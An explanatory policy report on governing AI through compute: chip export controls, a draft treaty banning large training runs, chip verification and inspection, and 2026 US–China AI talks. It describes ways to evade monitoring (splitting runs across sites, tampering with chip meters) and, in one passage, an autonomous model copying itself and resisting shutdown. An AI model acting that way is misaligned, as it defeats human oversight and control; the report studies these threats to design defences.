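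The critics reply that the American controls go much further than refusing to sell chips. Washington now claims authority over how foreign companies use chips they already own. CSIS also objects that the AI Diffusion Rule would have made other countries' ambitions depend on American goodwill while deliberately keeping them behind. Supporters of the rule had argued that few of those countries were serious competitors. CSIS answers that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed.

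The choice of countries adds to the complaint. The rule put Poland and the Baltic states in the middle tier, although they are NATO members that have strongly supported American security policy. CSIS judged that Malaysia stood to lose the most, because its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. But the rule would have helped buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. They already needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule would have let them buy small quantities without one.

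The security case for chip controls is more convincing when the same conditions apply to everyone. The AI Diffusion Rule openly ranked countries, but it also published limits and set out how companies could qualify for more chips. The UAE's arrangement spared it that treatment, but another country could not easily get the same terms without also having a trillion dollars invested in the United States. Such exceptions make it harder to believe that the controls are only about dangerous AI.

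Resentment can also make the controls less effective. American officials need local permission for inspections abroad, so they depend on governments that gain little from the rules. CSIS expects countries to drift away gradually rather than rebel openly, by buying from other suppliers and relying more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Few countries can switch while Nvidia's chips remain much better and Huawei has few to spare. So countries that cooperate in 2026 may do so because they depend on American chips, not because they accept the rules as fair.

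## Could several states restrain AI together through compute?

The United States and China could probably restrain frontier AI together if both wanted to, because most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. But they would have to inspect each other's sites, and the agreements they announced in 2026 include nothing about inspections.

One country acting alone would gain little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

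### What the draft agreement would ban

Scher, Barnett and colleagues drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) until developers can do so safely. They think reaching that point could take decades. Barnett bases his own regime on this draft.

Under the agreement, states would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, even those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP.

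The ban would begin well below the frontier. Its threshold is a tenth of the EU's and about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The limit on chips would therefore make it impractical to break the ban using one small cluster, but officials would need other ways to find unapproved runs between the two thresholds.

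Better algorithms would weaken both limits. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^23 next year, and 16 H100s could train it in about six months. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

### Why each part needs control of territory

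| Part of the regime | What governments have to do on their own soil |
|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Enter data centres, punish offenders and, if necessary, cut off the power |
| Chips in monitored data centres | Find privately owned chips and make the owners move them |
| Tracked chip production | Monitor the few factories that make advanced chips |
| Limits on research | Interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and prosecute violations |
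| Mutual inspection | Admit foreign inspectors, possibly to military sites |

An international agency could coordinate this work, but it could not search a building without the consent of the state that controls the site. The draft relies on police and intelligence agencies to find chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections of suspicious sites. It therefore needs the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and host countries such as Malaysia, as well as the United States and China.

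Scher and colleagues would give control of the agreement to an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. They expect the two countries to attract nearly all others by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and to apply sanctions if that fails. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects in countries that refused to join. Barnett accepts that this could mean military force.

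### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments, in four groups, that could make restraint too difficult or too costly. He rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
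| Thresholds | More efficient algorithms; new methods and longer inference | Training spread over many sites; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can run without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Two of the five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge. Once researchers know a more efficient way to train a model, no government can make all of them forget it. The other three involve models, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

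A model that could run without human help would be the hardest to contain, because it might obtain its own computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a report from the research organisation RAND that considers extreme responses, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

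Hardware is easier to recover, but smuggled chips often leave no formal records, and a government that expects a ban might stockpile chips in advance. Barnett thinks states could still recover chips from hidden facilities if they had enough political support, but very wide distribution might be effectively irreversible.

A reversible problem can also cause an irreversible one. In Barnett's analysis, eight of the other 14 developments, including a refusal of inspections, could directly lead to someone building a catastrophically dangerous model. If a government refused inspections for three years and then allowed them, a model that someone trained in the meantime would still exist.

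These ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. He does not estimate how likely each development is or how long it would take to reverse. The ratings are more useful for deciding what to protect first than for predicting when the option will disappear. Governments are already losing part of the option each year as algorithms improve.

Barnett recommends measures much milder than a ban. Governments would require new chips to verify their location in order to work, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and make developers report their models' capabilities. They would also encourage smaller customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, to keep the hardware in a few large data centres. The November 2026 rule could undermine this last aim, since a Chinese company that cannot rent chips abroad has more reason to buy or smuggle its own.

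### What could inspectors verify today?

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring chips or enforcing rules on them, from speculative to ready to use. The methods a treaty would need most are generally the least developed.

Inspectors can already visit data centres, and nothing technical prevents regular visits. Officials can use electricity records to find large computing sites and customs data to trace chip shipments. But they cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computation by power use alone, and no published study has measured how many false alarms this method would produce. Software that detects AI training is still unproven against operators who try to fool it.

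Other methods would let inspectors check the computation itself. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. The H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner may be able to interfere with them through the chip's firmware. Another method is proof of training, in which the developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. Inspectors then rerun the training for some of those intervals to see whether they get the same result. Nobody has yet made this practical for frontier training.

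Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the chips would have become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks that by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view, chipmaking could become too dispersed for governments to require these features.

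Until then, inspectors could more easily confirm that a data centre was switched off than confirm what it was computing. Barnett suggests that if states do not trust the monitoring, they could fall back on disconnecting their AI chips and letting rivals check that the chips have no power. This would give strong assurance about the declared chips, but the owners would lose all the income from running existing models on them.

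Spreading a training run over many sites would make inspection harder. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. RAND researchers calculated that a developer could in theory disguise a run of that size as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the draft's monitoring begins. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The traffic may be hard to spot, since the sites that trained another model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

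### Is evidence of tampering enough?

The owner of a chip has physical access to any monitoring device inside it and could tamper with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that, to deter companies and criminals, the device only has to make tampering cost more than obeying the rules. A state with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive to be plausible. The more serious threat from a state is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

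Ansari therefore recommends the standard used in nuclear inspections, that cheating should leave evidence for inspectors to find later. A state could still cheat, but it would risk exposure.

Whether this is enough for AI depends on how quickly inspectors find the evidence. Suppose a state secretly diverts 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the chips would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in three days but need almost ten months to reach 10^26, the scale of recent frontier models. Monthly inspections would probably uncover the project before it produced a frontier model, while yearly ones might not. If better algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a month.

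Late evidence of a violation is also less useful for AI than for uranium, because inspectors can seal or remove enriched uranium but cannot confirm that a state has deleted a model.

### A less restrictive design

Belfield would let frontier training continue under supervision. He proposes four institutions, which governments could build one at a time:

- Domestic regulation, under which developers assess the risks of a large training run before starting it. Regulators might later have to approve each run and each release.
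- An International AI Agency, which would set common standards, check compliance and share the benefits of AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes nuclear energy as well as inspecting it.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would export advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.
- A joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training at highly secure sites.

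The Secure Chips Agreement gives countries a reason to accept the rest. A country that refused inspections could keep the chips it had, but these would become outdated as better ones appeared. Chip exporters could begin with a register of sales and transfers. Belfield thinks this would need reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would check the register, and future chips could include security features.

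This design requires less of governments than the draft agreement does. They would not have to stop their own companies, and the design builds on existing export controls and safety institutes. The registers and audits would also help governments impose a ban later if they decided they needed one.

But Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, because of mistrust, fears of espionage and Chinese anger at the export controls. That would leave out the country whose restraint the United States most needs, and a joint Western project might make China race harder. Belfield replies that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the controls in force when he wrote did not.

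Progress might also be too slow. The IAEA took 13 years from its founding to complete its model agreement on inspections. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades to build, and that the case for them would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training made large clusters unnecessary.

### Would states accept inspectors?

Inspections of data centres could expose military secrets, customers' data and model weights worth billions of dollars. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspections obstructed arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and spying, which needed no consent. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. American AI companies, as well as the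 Chinese government, could therefore oppose AI inspections.

The later START treaties did include such inspections. Barnett cites them as a precedent but doubts that leaders would accept the same for data centres today, and thinks they might if they saw no other way to avoid a catastrophe. Belfield would limit what inspectors see, for example by letting them check randomly chosen racks for tampering without seeing what the chips compute. That could protect trade secrets, but a military that wants to hide how many chips it has would still object.

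### Limits on research

To enforce the research limits, governments might have to track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Officials would also have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to pursue, and their decisions could affect universities and companies with no interest in superintelligence.

Barnett replies that governments could limit the restrictions to research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the monitoring. He also thinks few people can significantly advance the frontier, so a government that moved many of them into a secret programme might attract attention. Foreign inspectors would still struggle to show that no such programme existed, and interviews would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research.

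Limits on chips are a poor substitute for restrictions on people, because many past innovations needed little hardware. A long ban would therefore have to restrict people as well, which may be its least acceptable feature in a free society.

### Who would be in charge?

The draft would let the two strongest AI powers control everyone else's access to the technology. Other countries could join the executive council only later, and those without a frontier developer might never be able to have one. Critics make a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets some states keep nuclear weapons but bars others from having them.

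Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could change the rules quickly, and that no agreement will work without the two countries that matter most. Under the ban, those countries would also sacrifice the most at first. The United States would give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues count as a drawback of the proposal.

A government could still use chip monitoring and lists of researchers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian control, though they think the present course creates more. Remote off-switches for chips would add to the fear of domination if one country controlled them. Some proposals would require several governments to approve any use of the switches, but Ansari finds that nobody has designed such a system in detail.

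### Would restraint cost more than it saves?

A halt lasting decades would mean giving up whatever benefits better AI might have brought, including new medicines. It would also hurt investors who paid for data centres expecting rapid progress. The harm will grow as more businesses and public services come to depend on AI.

Scher and colleagues answer that continued use of existing models would preserve much of the value, and that the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction. They write that many experts put this risk at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most respondents gave a lower figure. All these numbers are opinions about something that has never happened. Someone who put the risk at one in 10,000 could reasonably reject a halt that someone who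 put it at one in ten would support.

Keeping the option of a halt open is much less burdensome than imposing one. Someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake today could still support a chip register, location checks and reports on dangerous capabilities, in case the evidence changes. These measures have drawbacks, especially for privacy, but they do not require anyone to agree now about the risk of extinction.

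### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". That goal suits both governments because neither has to limit its own developers.

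In September the White House announced a U.S.-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. It was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). InfoCom's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

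Bessent set out a fuller agenda on 10 November that included testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its rule on remote access to chips. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader account, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It said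 Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work.

The promise about military decisions does not limit training, so a country could keep it while building the most powerful model its chips allowed. The promise extends a narrower 2024 agreement, in which Xi and President Biden said that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

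The two governments also disagree about who should make wider rules. China wants the United Nations to play a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Given these views, the United States is unlikely to accept a shared limit on training.

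Chips are the hardest subject for these talks. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Beijing's Tsinghua University, told AFP in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. Separating the subjects may help diplomats agree on an incident channel, but a joint limit on training would require them to discuss how many chips each country has and where it keeps them. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China has threatened to retaliate against the new American restrictions. The presidents' next chance to discuss the dispute in person is the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
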